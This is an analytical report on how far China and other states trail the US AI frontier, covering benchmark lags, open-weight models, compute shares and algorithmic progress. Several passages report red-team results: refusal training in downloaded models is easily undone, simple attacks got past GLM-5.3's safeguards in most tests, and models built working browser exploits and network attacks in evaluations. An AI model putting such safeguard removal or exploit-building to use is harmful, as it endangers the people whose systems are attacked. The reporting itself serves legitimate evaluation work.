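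The forward lags are longer because they refer to a stronger model. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April, and scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161, about 5.5 points above K3. The calendar lag leaves this model out because it is measured from the older American model that K3 resembles. K3 launched a little over three months after Mythos Preview, and closing the 5.5-point gap at Moonshot's rate of 13.8 points a year would take nearly five more months. The total is about eight months, close to the 8.6 that scaling01 gets from a fitted trend line. This assumes that Moonshot's progress continues in a straight line, and the central date for matching Mythos Preview, 23 December 2026, is close.

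Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, gave a similar but less formal estimate of the calendar lag. He thought K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and added that the lag is fewer months than before, but the months "are denser now".

Some observers suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to do well on popular benchmarks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, found K3 brittle in a way that suggested this, though he co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) provides good evidence against the strongest version of the suspicion. In a test of office work built on entirely private data, K3 came second with a rating of 1543, behind Fable 5 at 1574. On a standard Elo scale, that gap means Fable 5 would win only about 54% of comparisons with K3. However, K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

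Kimi K3 was near the frontier at some valuable kinds of work and well behind at others. UK AISI and CAISI tested only its cyber skills, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the leading American models in that area.

The ability to speed up AI research matters most for the argument about short timelines, and the evidence on it is mixed. scaling01 places K3 level with Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which helps researchers run more experiments. But research also requires reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and K3's poor results in hard mathematics suggest it is weak at this. The wider scale therefore seems the better guide to how far behind China is on the way to transformative AI, while the narrower one is more useful for predicting who will win customers.

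### Gaps of a few percent

Other sources report that the gap has almost closed. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reports that it was about 3% by October. The article also quotes Stanford University's annual AI Index, which found in March that the best American model was 2.7% ahead and that the gap had "effectively closed".

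A percentage difference between scores can't be turned into a lag without knowing how fast the scores were rising. It is often a poor measure of ability too. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 800 points are 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the difference to 20% without changing any prediction about which problems each model solves. On tests with a maximum score, the percentage shrinks as both models approach the maximum. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2% behind GPT-5.5 on average across the three mathematics contests in CAISI's May evaluation, but 44% behind on PortBench.

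The 3% figure followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. A month later, Artificial Analysis ran a harder set of tests on an updated version of that model. It scored 32 points, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report (杨, 2026).

Most people who convert the recent results into a lag in months use the Artificial Analysis index or a similar measure. The developer yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an earlier version of the index to find when a closed model first matched each leading open one. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, while CAISI puts the same models eight and about six months behind. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap is two to three months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, in a report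 quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months. On the ECI, K3 reduced the lag only to about five months, near the low end of the range since 2023.

### Models the public hasn't seen

Most of these figures rely on release dates, but a company can use a model before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, though it may have differed from the one partners received in April. The public got Fable 5, which has almost the same ECI score, on 9 June. Dating that level of ability by public releases alone would therefore put it about three and a half months too late.

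Chinese companies also have their models for some time before releasing them, so only the difference between the two countries' delays adds to the lag. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month. The difference may be larger for models as capable as Mythos Preview, because Anthropic and OpenAI have more reason to hold such models back while they work out the risks and legal position. In July, scaling01 also suspected that China's apparent catch-up was partly due to timing, and that OpenAI had already finished training GPT-6. By late October, GPT-6 Astra was public and ranked second by Artificial Analysis.

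This problem is likely to get worse as AI comes closer to automating much of AI companies' own research. A company with a model that can do this could benefit from it for months before any outside tester sees it. The decision period begins when the leader has the model, even if nobody else knows. Public comparisons could then show China close behind the United States when the best American model, not yet tested publicly, was further ahead.

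### The gap since October 2026

On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index, which gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. *Aufholjagd* (Schock, 2026) reported that a few days earlier Moonshot's new Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had scored 55 to Opus 5.5's 58. On version 5, Kimi scored 46 and Opus 5.5 still scored 58, so the gap grew from 3 points to 12 although neither model had changed.

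This suggests that the earlier index understated the gap, either because Chinese developers had tuned their models to public tests or because the new tests contain more long and complicated tasks. It isn't evidence that China fell behind in October. Artificial Analysis moved away from public tests and added longer tasks at the same time, so we can't separate the two explanations using the total score. Kimi K3's strong result on private office tasks counts somewhat against the first explanation. Either way, CAISI is no longer the only tester to find that Chinese models look weaker on harder and less familiar tests.

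What happened next is better evidence about the trend, because the index stayed the same. By 8 December the best American score had risen from 58 to 65, with Claude Fable 5.2, while the best Chinese score had risen from 46 to 47, as Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports. The gap grew from 12 points to 18 in six weeks, and no Chinese model remained in the top ten. (Huxiu also compares this with a gap of 4 points in January, but that figure comes from an older version of the index.)

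Release timing doesn't fully explain the growth in the gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in November, but Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 2 December and MiniMax released M4, the joint leader among Chinese models, the next day. MiniMax's models also improved. Artificial Analysis gave M4 a score of 47, up from 19 for its predecessor, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). On a set of autonomous science tasks, M4 scored 43% and its predecessor less than 1%, but GPT-6 Astra had scored 63% in October. MiniMax has said that its next model will come closer to Opus 5.5, which was already public in October, but does not promise that it will do better. Anthropic has since released a stronger model.

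The best Chinese model of December was still 11 points below the best American model of October, so a lag of only a few weeks is no longer plausible on these tests. But six weeks of results on one index are limited evidence, and nobody can yet estimate the lag in months from version 5 of the index with any confidence, because few older models have scores on it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

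The Chinese models have also lost much of their price advantage. By Huxiu's figures, GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task and scores 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs $1.01 and scores 57. Measuring the lag by scores alone leaves out cost, which affects how much work a country can get from its models.

Trend lines have been poor predictors of when trailing models will catch up. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended the Artificial Analysis trends and forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. MiniMax released M4 that day, but it was 18 points behind the frontier, and Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* lists it as proprietary rather than open-weight.

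### Whether the lag is growing

The lag has clearly shrunk over four years. Chow recalls that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead. The largest gap in Epoch AI's data since 2023 is 14 months. From mid-2025 to mid-2026, estimates from the ECI and CAISI ranged from about three to eight months, with no clear trend after accounting for Chinese releases and changes of test. scaling01's trend lines for the two countries never meet on the ECI, although they would have crossed in late 2027 on the old Artificial Analysis index.

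Results since October suggest that the lag is growing. The best estimate for December 2026 seems to be a calendar lag of six to nine months and a forward lag of perhaps eight to twelve. The forward lag is less certain because it depends on whether Chinese developers can keep up their pace, but it is the one that matters for the timing condition. China could help settle the outcome as a builder of transformative AI only if the decision period lasted longer than the forward lag, not just longer than the seven-month average. If the period lasts twelve months, China would build transformative AI shortly before the outcome is fixed or just too late to affect it.

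## How far behind other states are, as builders and as users

The best French model of May 2025 was about eight months behind the American frontier, not much further than China has been on average. Few other trailing states have produced models that have been compared with the frontier on a common scale, so estimates of their lag as builders are partly guesswork. Their lag as users is easier to measure, because any of them can download the best open-weight model. The best open-weight model was three months behind the frontier on one index in early December 2026, and four to ten months behind on most other tests this year.

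### Models built elsewhere

In October 2025 Epoch AI published ECI scores for several models from France's Mistral AI, and its May 2026 table includes an older Mistral model, Mixtral 8x22B. The two tables use slightly different scales, so each lag below compares scores within a single table. Each lag is counted from the first American model that scored at least as high.

| Mistral model | Released | ECI score | First American model at that level | Lag |
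|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 121.2 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 months |
| Mistral Large 2, updated | November 2024 | 128.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 5 months |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 134.2 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 8 months |

An error of three points either way would put Mistral Medium 3's lag between five and eight months. The model also scored ten points below OpenAI's o3, which had come out three weeks earlier.

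France's problem at that time wasn't a lack of computing power for the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about six times as many as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 came out a month after the updated Mistral model and scored nearly four points higher.

Mistral has probably fallen further behind since. The American company xAI used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, released in July 2025, while Schwab and colleagues still placed Mistral below 10²⁶ a year later. France now seems likely to lag by a year or more, but this is an inference from computing power, not a measurement.

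The United Arab Emirates started much further back. Falcon-40B, which the state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released in May 2023, scored 103.5 on the ECI when GPT-4 was already at 126. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-4 and o3, which was released two years later.

Britain's position depends on whether one counts Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American owner, as British. In its October 2025 table, Epoch AI listed the company's Gemini models as both British and American, which would have put Britain at or near the frontier. In May 2026 it listed the company's models as American only. The second label fits this argument better because the American parent owns the models and most of the chips, but the British government still has legal authority over the people and offices in London.

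### From scratch or from someone else's model

A developer can train a model from scratch or start from an open-weight model and train it further, for instance on text in the local language. Developers in trailing states have done both, by their own accounts:

| State | From scratch | Starting from a foreign open model |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | GigaChat 3 Ultra (Sber) | YandexGPT 5 Pro, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 |
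| United Arab Emirates | Falcon-40B | K2 Think, from Qwen 2.5 |
| India | Sarvam 105B | Sarvam-M, from Mistral Small |
| Japan | PLaMo-100B (Preferred Networks) | Rakuten AI 7B, from Mistral 7B |
| South Korea | K-EXAONE (LG) | Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, in part |

Naver's model used only one component from Qwen 2.5, the image encoder, which processes pictures. In January 2026 the South Korean government dropped the company from its programme to build a national model because of this.

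An adapted model starts as far behind as the model it is built on. Yandex released YandexGPT 5 Pro in February 2025 and built it on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which had come out five months earlier, in September 2024. Further training can make up some of this lag. In July 2023 Stability AI, a British company, released an adaptation of Meta's Llama 2-70B two days after Meta released the original. The adaptation scored 116.4 on the ECI, compared with 113.1 for the original, but the error ranges overlap, so the gain may not be real.

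For models trained from scratch, the best available comparison comes from South Korea. When LG introduced K-EXAONE around the start of 2026, it reported that the model did slightly better than Qwen3-235B across 13 benchmarks. American models had passed that Qwen model's ECI score by mid-April 2025, so LG's figures imply a lag of about nine months. The true lag is probably longer, because LG chose the benchmarks.

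Developers in Russia, India and Japan tend to report results in their own languages and against rivals they choose, which makes their lag hard to calculate. If nine months is near the best that a rich company outside the frontier states can manage, one to two years is a reasonable guess for most of the others. BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's annual report, counts five leading models from South Korea in 2025, 30 from China and 50 from the United States, but these counts are a poor measure of lag because a country can release five good models and still be a year behind.

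Less is known about Iran and North Korea as builders. Neither has made public a large model that outsiders could compare with frontier models, and American export rules bar both from buying advanced AI chips, so any they have must have come from smugglers or middlemen. The evidence about their use of AI is better. Google reported in January 2025 that hacking groups linked to Iran used its Gemini models more than any other state-backed groups it tracked, and that North Korean groups used Gemini for tasks such as drafting job applications, probably for workers who hide their nationality to get jobs at foreign companies. Governments that can use an American company's online service this way can certainly also download open-weight models.

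### Computing power outside the frontier states

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* bases its October 2026 estimates on customs records and data on domestic chip production. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), says the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. If China's share stayed near 10%, the share for all other countries fell to about 12%.

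These figures show where the chips are located, but their owner is often in another country. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and all five run data centres abroad. A government can tax or regulate an American-owned data centre on its territory, and might seize one in an emergency, but it can't count on those chips for a national training run.

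There is still a lot of hardware outside the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit, and the 18% outside those two states is about three million. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in training, so 30,000 of them could finish a 10²⁶-operation run in a little over three months. A run the size of Grok 4's would need 150,000 to finish in the same time, or one in twenty of the chips outside the two frontier states.

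Trailing states have almost a fifth of the AI chips but do almost none of the largest training runs. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* adds up the estimated training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, splitting multinational models equally between countries. As of August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. The chips in trailing states are divided among many owners, and much of the hardware runs models that someone else trained.

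The balance is also unlikely to change much by 2031. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects about 15% of the world's computing power for China, 5% for Europe and 11% for the rest of the world outside the United States. Trailing states together would then have 16%, slightly less than today, though the comparison is loose because the forecast measures computing power by electricity use. Europe's share of that total would shrink. A few very large projects planned elsewhere add up to almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 gigawatts projected for the whole of Europe.

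### How far behind the best open model is

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. An open model could therefore score slightly lower than a closed one and still count as level with it, as long as the difference could be due to chance. When Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher, the average rose to six months. It thinks even this may be too short, because open models do worse on private tests and closed labs don't release all their best models.

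*How far behind are open models*, published on the forum LessWrong in spring 2026, compared how far open models lag behind closed ones on public and private benchmarks. It used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For each benchmark, it set thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

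Developers who tune their models to public tests would produce this pattern, but two problems with the private tests could also contribute. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse than the original. Two of the benchmarks classed as private, the ARC-AGI tests, are only partly private, and closed developers may have had an advantage on them. Both problems would make the gap on private tests look longer than it is.

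The most recent estimate of the lag is the shortest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

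| Test | When | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, near-ties count as level | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| ECI, strictly higher score needed | January–May 2026 | 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Nine public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Eight private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models* |
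| Artificial Analysis' long-run index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |

The lags on tests of particular skills fall in the middle of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber skills in October.

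Raschka's estimate of three months is probably too short for the hardest work, since Kimi K3.1 Pro fell well behind on the version of Artificial Analysis' index that relies mostly on private tests. About six months seems a fair single estimate of the lag for a state that uses open models, though judging by the private tests, it could be nearer ten months on unfamiliar problems.

Nobody has shown clearly whether the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models* finds that it was shortest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found the opposite, with open models doubling their horizon every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in finding that open models are catching up. But its estimate of the present lag, 4.4 months,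 is close to Epoch AI's. The closed models' horizon grows by a factor of 1.74 in that time, so when the best closed model can do a 12-hour task half the time, the best open model can do a 7-hour task half the time.

By summer 2026 these models were good enough for much paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, whereas hardly anyone had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work.

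### What a downloaded model can and can't do

A state with the weights can run the model on its own machines, so no data goes back to the developer and the developer can't change the model. The state can also train it further for its own language, ministries or weapons laboratories. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that users can also remove the safeguards. A closed developer can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and ban users because it controls access to the model. The main safeguard left in a downloaded model is its training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can often undo easily.

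Some developers' safeguards are easy to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and report that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's models.

Downloading a model gives a state much less help with building the next one, because the weights come without most of what produced them. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of the training data that the usual definition of open source requires. A public consortium in Switzerland has published the weights, data and code of its national model, but that model is far from the frontier. Even with a full recipe, the state would need chips and engineers for its own training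 run and for many smaller experiments beforehand. The downloaded model could do some of the engineering, and this may become important if AI takes over more AI research. But the leader would be doing the same with a better model and far more chips.

Chips also limit how much work a state can get out of the model it has. Amazon's Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token, the word fragment that a model produces at each step. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.1 terabytes, so a single installation needs at least 14 H100s to hold them in memory. Each token takes about 2 × 55 billion operations, or 1.1 × 10¹¹. If an H100 runs at a fifth of its peak speed, which is optimistic for this kind of work, it produces about 1,800 tokens a second, enough for 36 copies of the model working at 50 tokens a second each.

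A million copies would then need about 28,000 H100s. A ministry with 1,000 chips could run 36,000 copies, which is plenty for translation, intelligence analysis or hacking, while an American company with a million chips could run 36 million. Two states with the same model can therefore have very different amounts of AI labour, and a lag measured in months does not capture this difference.

Small models need less hardware but lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. Even a poor state or a criminal group can therefore use AI that is within about a year of the frontier for some tasks.

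### The Kimi K3 cyber test

The clearest test of the capabilities someone gets by downloading a model came in July 2026, when two government bodies, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI, tested Kimi K3's cyber skills shortly before Moonshot published its weights. They turned off the safeguards around the American comparison models to measure the most those models could do.

One part of the evaluation used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. Models earn partial credit for intermediate steps. The last step is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 reached that step on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. With partial credit included, Kimi K3 scored 32% and the leading models scored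 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

In the other part, Kimi K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open model of the previous month. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

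UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gives it access to the network. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately left a route through it, so the result is weak evidence about well-guarded targets. The comparison with other models is less precise than usual because Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench.

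The reassuring half of the result held for about a month. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete exploits without human help, which Anthropic's Mythos Preview had been the first to do in April. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It identified the flaws being fixed and built an attack that could steal passwords from anyone who opened a web page. The computing cost about $1,000, which any state can afford.

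In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model matched Anthropic's on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot published the weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. It judges that the gap has broadly held since July.

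Even if the gap stays the same, states that download models gain ability quickly because the frontier is moving. For a bank or a power company, the skill available to an attacker matters more than how far the attacker is behind the best laboratory. States that arrive late could do great harm with such models even if they can't decide the outcome, and cyber attacks are the strongest reason to think they could do such harm.

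### Who decides the users' lag

For most trailing states, the lag in building is probably a year or more and the lag in use is about six months. If the decision period is 12 months, many of these states would have transformative AI in time to use it, provided that someone published the weights, but almost none would have built it. They control only their lag in building. Unless they steal weights, their lag in use depends on what a few companies in the United States and China choose to release, and on whether the two governments allow it.

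Several developers now withhold the weights of their best models. Meta, whose Llama models were for years the best-known open-weight family, offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service. Alibaba published the weights of its strongest model in July 2025 but has since sold access to Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus. MiniMax's M4 is also proprietary.

Others have moved the opposite way. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon published those of Ergo on 1 December. Mozilla reports that between July and September a major American laboratory returned to open weights, and that Washington debated a ban on open models and decided against it. There has been no general retreat from openness in either country so far, though developers have become more selective about which models they publish.

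Raschka's figures suggest how much users' lag depends on open models from each country. If Chinese developers had published nothing this autumn, the best open model in early December might have been Ergo, and users would have been about six months behind instead of three. If American developers had published nothing, users would still have been three months behind, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Ergo.

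If developers in the United States and China stopped releasing open models, the lag would grow by a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, so it would be a full year behind by the start of September 2027. States that relied on it would then be outside a 12-month decision period, even if their own laboratories, chips and laws had not changed. Their only alternative would be paid access to closed models.

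## How computing power and better algorithms set the lag

A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power should be about 11 months behind if the two are otherwise alike. The best Chinese developers have been closer than that on average, partly because they copy methods and partly because they rent chips abroad. In November 2026 the United States moved to stop the renting.

### From compute to months

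Developers use compute to train larger models on more data and to run the experiments that improve the next model. Better algorithms have the same effect as extra compute because they get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company has four times as much compute after a year and its algorithms are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown by a factor of g = 4 × 3 = 12.

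Suppose a follower always has 1/k of the leader's compute, uses equally good algorithms and grows at the same rate. It reaches the leader's present level when its own effective compute has grown k-fold. Over L years it grows by g^L, so g^L = k, and

L = ln k / ln g.

With k = 10 and g = 12, the lag is 0.93 years, or about 11 months. With k = 1,000, it is about 33 months. The second follower has a hundred times less compute than the first but is only three times as far behind. Halving a follower's compute adds a little over three months to its lag. The calendar lag and the forward lag are equal here.

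Current estimates barely change g. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about 5x a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates of algorithmic progress and gets about 2.5x, which makes g about 12.5. Spending data are consistent with the 5x figure. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite a figure that AI chip performance per dollar has doubled about every two years. If that has continued, the two companies' compute is growing roughly 4x to 6x a year.

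For China, k is much less certain. These are three ways to estimate it from figures that Epoch AI has published:

| Comparison | k | Lag if g = 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the United States and in China since 2022 | 7 | 9 months |
| Anthropic's 2025 compute spending and that of MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined | over 10 | over 11 months |
| Training compute of xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | 33 | 17 months |

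All three lags are longer than China's average lag of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A seven-month lag implies k = 12.5^(7/12), or about 4.4, so Chinese developers have performed as if they had nearly a quarter of the leader's compute rather than a tenth.

Part of the difference comes from how k is measured. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian in the first row. The third row compares single models, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 is probably inefficient for its size. The measured lag may also be too short, since Chinese models do worse on private tests than on public ones. But some of the difference is probably real, because the assumption of equally good algorithms is wrong. DeepSeek-V3, for example, outscored Mistral Large 2 with much less compute.

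### Why better algorithms help the leader too

It is tempting to think that as AI gets cheaper to train, everyone will catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown built a simple model to show why this doesn't follow. A developer invests i dollars in training. A function f_h, the price performance of hardware, turns the dollars into a number of operations. A second function f_a, algorithmic efficiency, turns the operations into performance p:

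p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys better performance.

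For example, suppose the leader trains with 10²⁶ operations and the follower with 10²⁵, and neither buys more chips. If algorithms improve 2.5x a year, the follower matches the leader's original model after two and a half years. By then the leader's effective compute has also grown tenfold, so the ratio between them is still ten, and the follower can't close the gap without improvements that the leader doesn't get.

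Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that overseeing these investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". This supports concentrating governance effort, but only temporarily, because the access effect later gives many more developers the same capabilities.

Followers can catch up with the leader on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing. Once the leader reaches a ceiling like this, followers keep improving until they reach it too, though later. Some uses of AI, such as routine translation, probably have a ceiling that today's models are near. There is no sign of one in AI research, and in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, even a small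 advantage can matter a lot. Pilz and colleagues give financial trading and lawsuits as examples of such contests, and the same may be true of cyber attack and defence.

Secrecy helps the leader. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which their teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than customers do.

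The formula can include secrecy. Let c be the yearly growth of compute and a the yearly improvement in algorithms, so that g = c × a, and suppose the follower gets each improvement d years late. Then

L = (ln k + d ln a) / ln g.

If k = 10, c = 5, a = 2.5 and copying takes seven months, the lag rises from 11 months to about 13.5. The increase is smaller than the copying delay because the follower's compute keeps growing while it waits for the method. On these figures, secrecy adds less to the lag than a tenfold shortage of chips does. It would add much more if algorithms started to improve faster than the supply of chips grows.

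### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than 2x a year to 60x. Most figures for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, are below 5x, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* summarizes the literature's estimates as several times a year. One widely used estimate is that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, which is 2.8x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this alongside a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6x when the amount of data and model size are fixed.

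Tadepalli's 2.5x estimate has a range of about 1.5x to 7.5x. The main estimate behind it uses the falling prices of open-weight models to infer how much less compute they need to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. This measures the compute needed to run a model, not to train one, and it comes from only a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli combined it with three estimates from training.

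Estimates based on when someone first matched an earlier model with less compute are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the compute needed fell by 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, but called the method quite unreliable because it had so little data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI, published a similar analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It took the model that reached each score on the Artificial Analysis index with the least compute and calculated how fast that amount fell. The weighted average was 60x a year, but the analysis gave 20x as its best guess, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 200x.

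The table shows what each estimate implies for a follower with a tenth of the compute, if compute grows 5x a year.

| Source of the estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Lag when k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6x | 13 months |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5x | 11 months |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8x | 10 months |
| Amodei's guess | 4x | 9 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10x | 7 months |
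| MIRI, the author's guess | 20x | 6 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60x | 5 months |

The high estimates fit China's record better, and in principle the catch-up studies behind them measure what the formula requires: how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls after the leader has reached it. But the fit is partly circular. Later models may reach an old score with little compute because their developers trained them on a stronger model's outputs or tuned them to the test, and both would count as algorithmic progress in these studies. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader thought that 16x to 26x, the range for several middling scores, was reasonable or slightly high.

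The catch-up figures are useful for predicting how soon a follower will match an old score by any available means. A range of 2x to 4x is safer for estimating how well the follower would do without access to the leader's models, which the catch-up figures predict poorly.

### Gains that depend on scale

The formula also assumes that a new method helps a small developer as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from small language models one at a time and measuring how much more compute the models needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. Together, those tested reduced it by less than 10x, far below the 22,000x an earlier study had estimated for progress from 2012 to 2023.

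They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at several sizes. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and modern language models are based on it. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute used for 2023 models gives a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large models, gives a further 3.7-fold gain.

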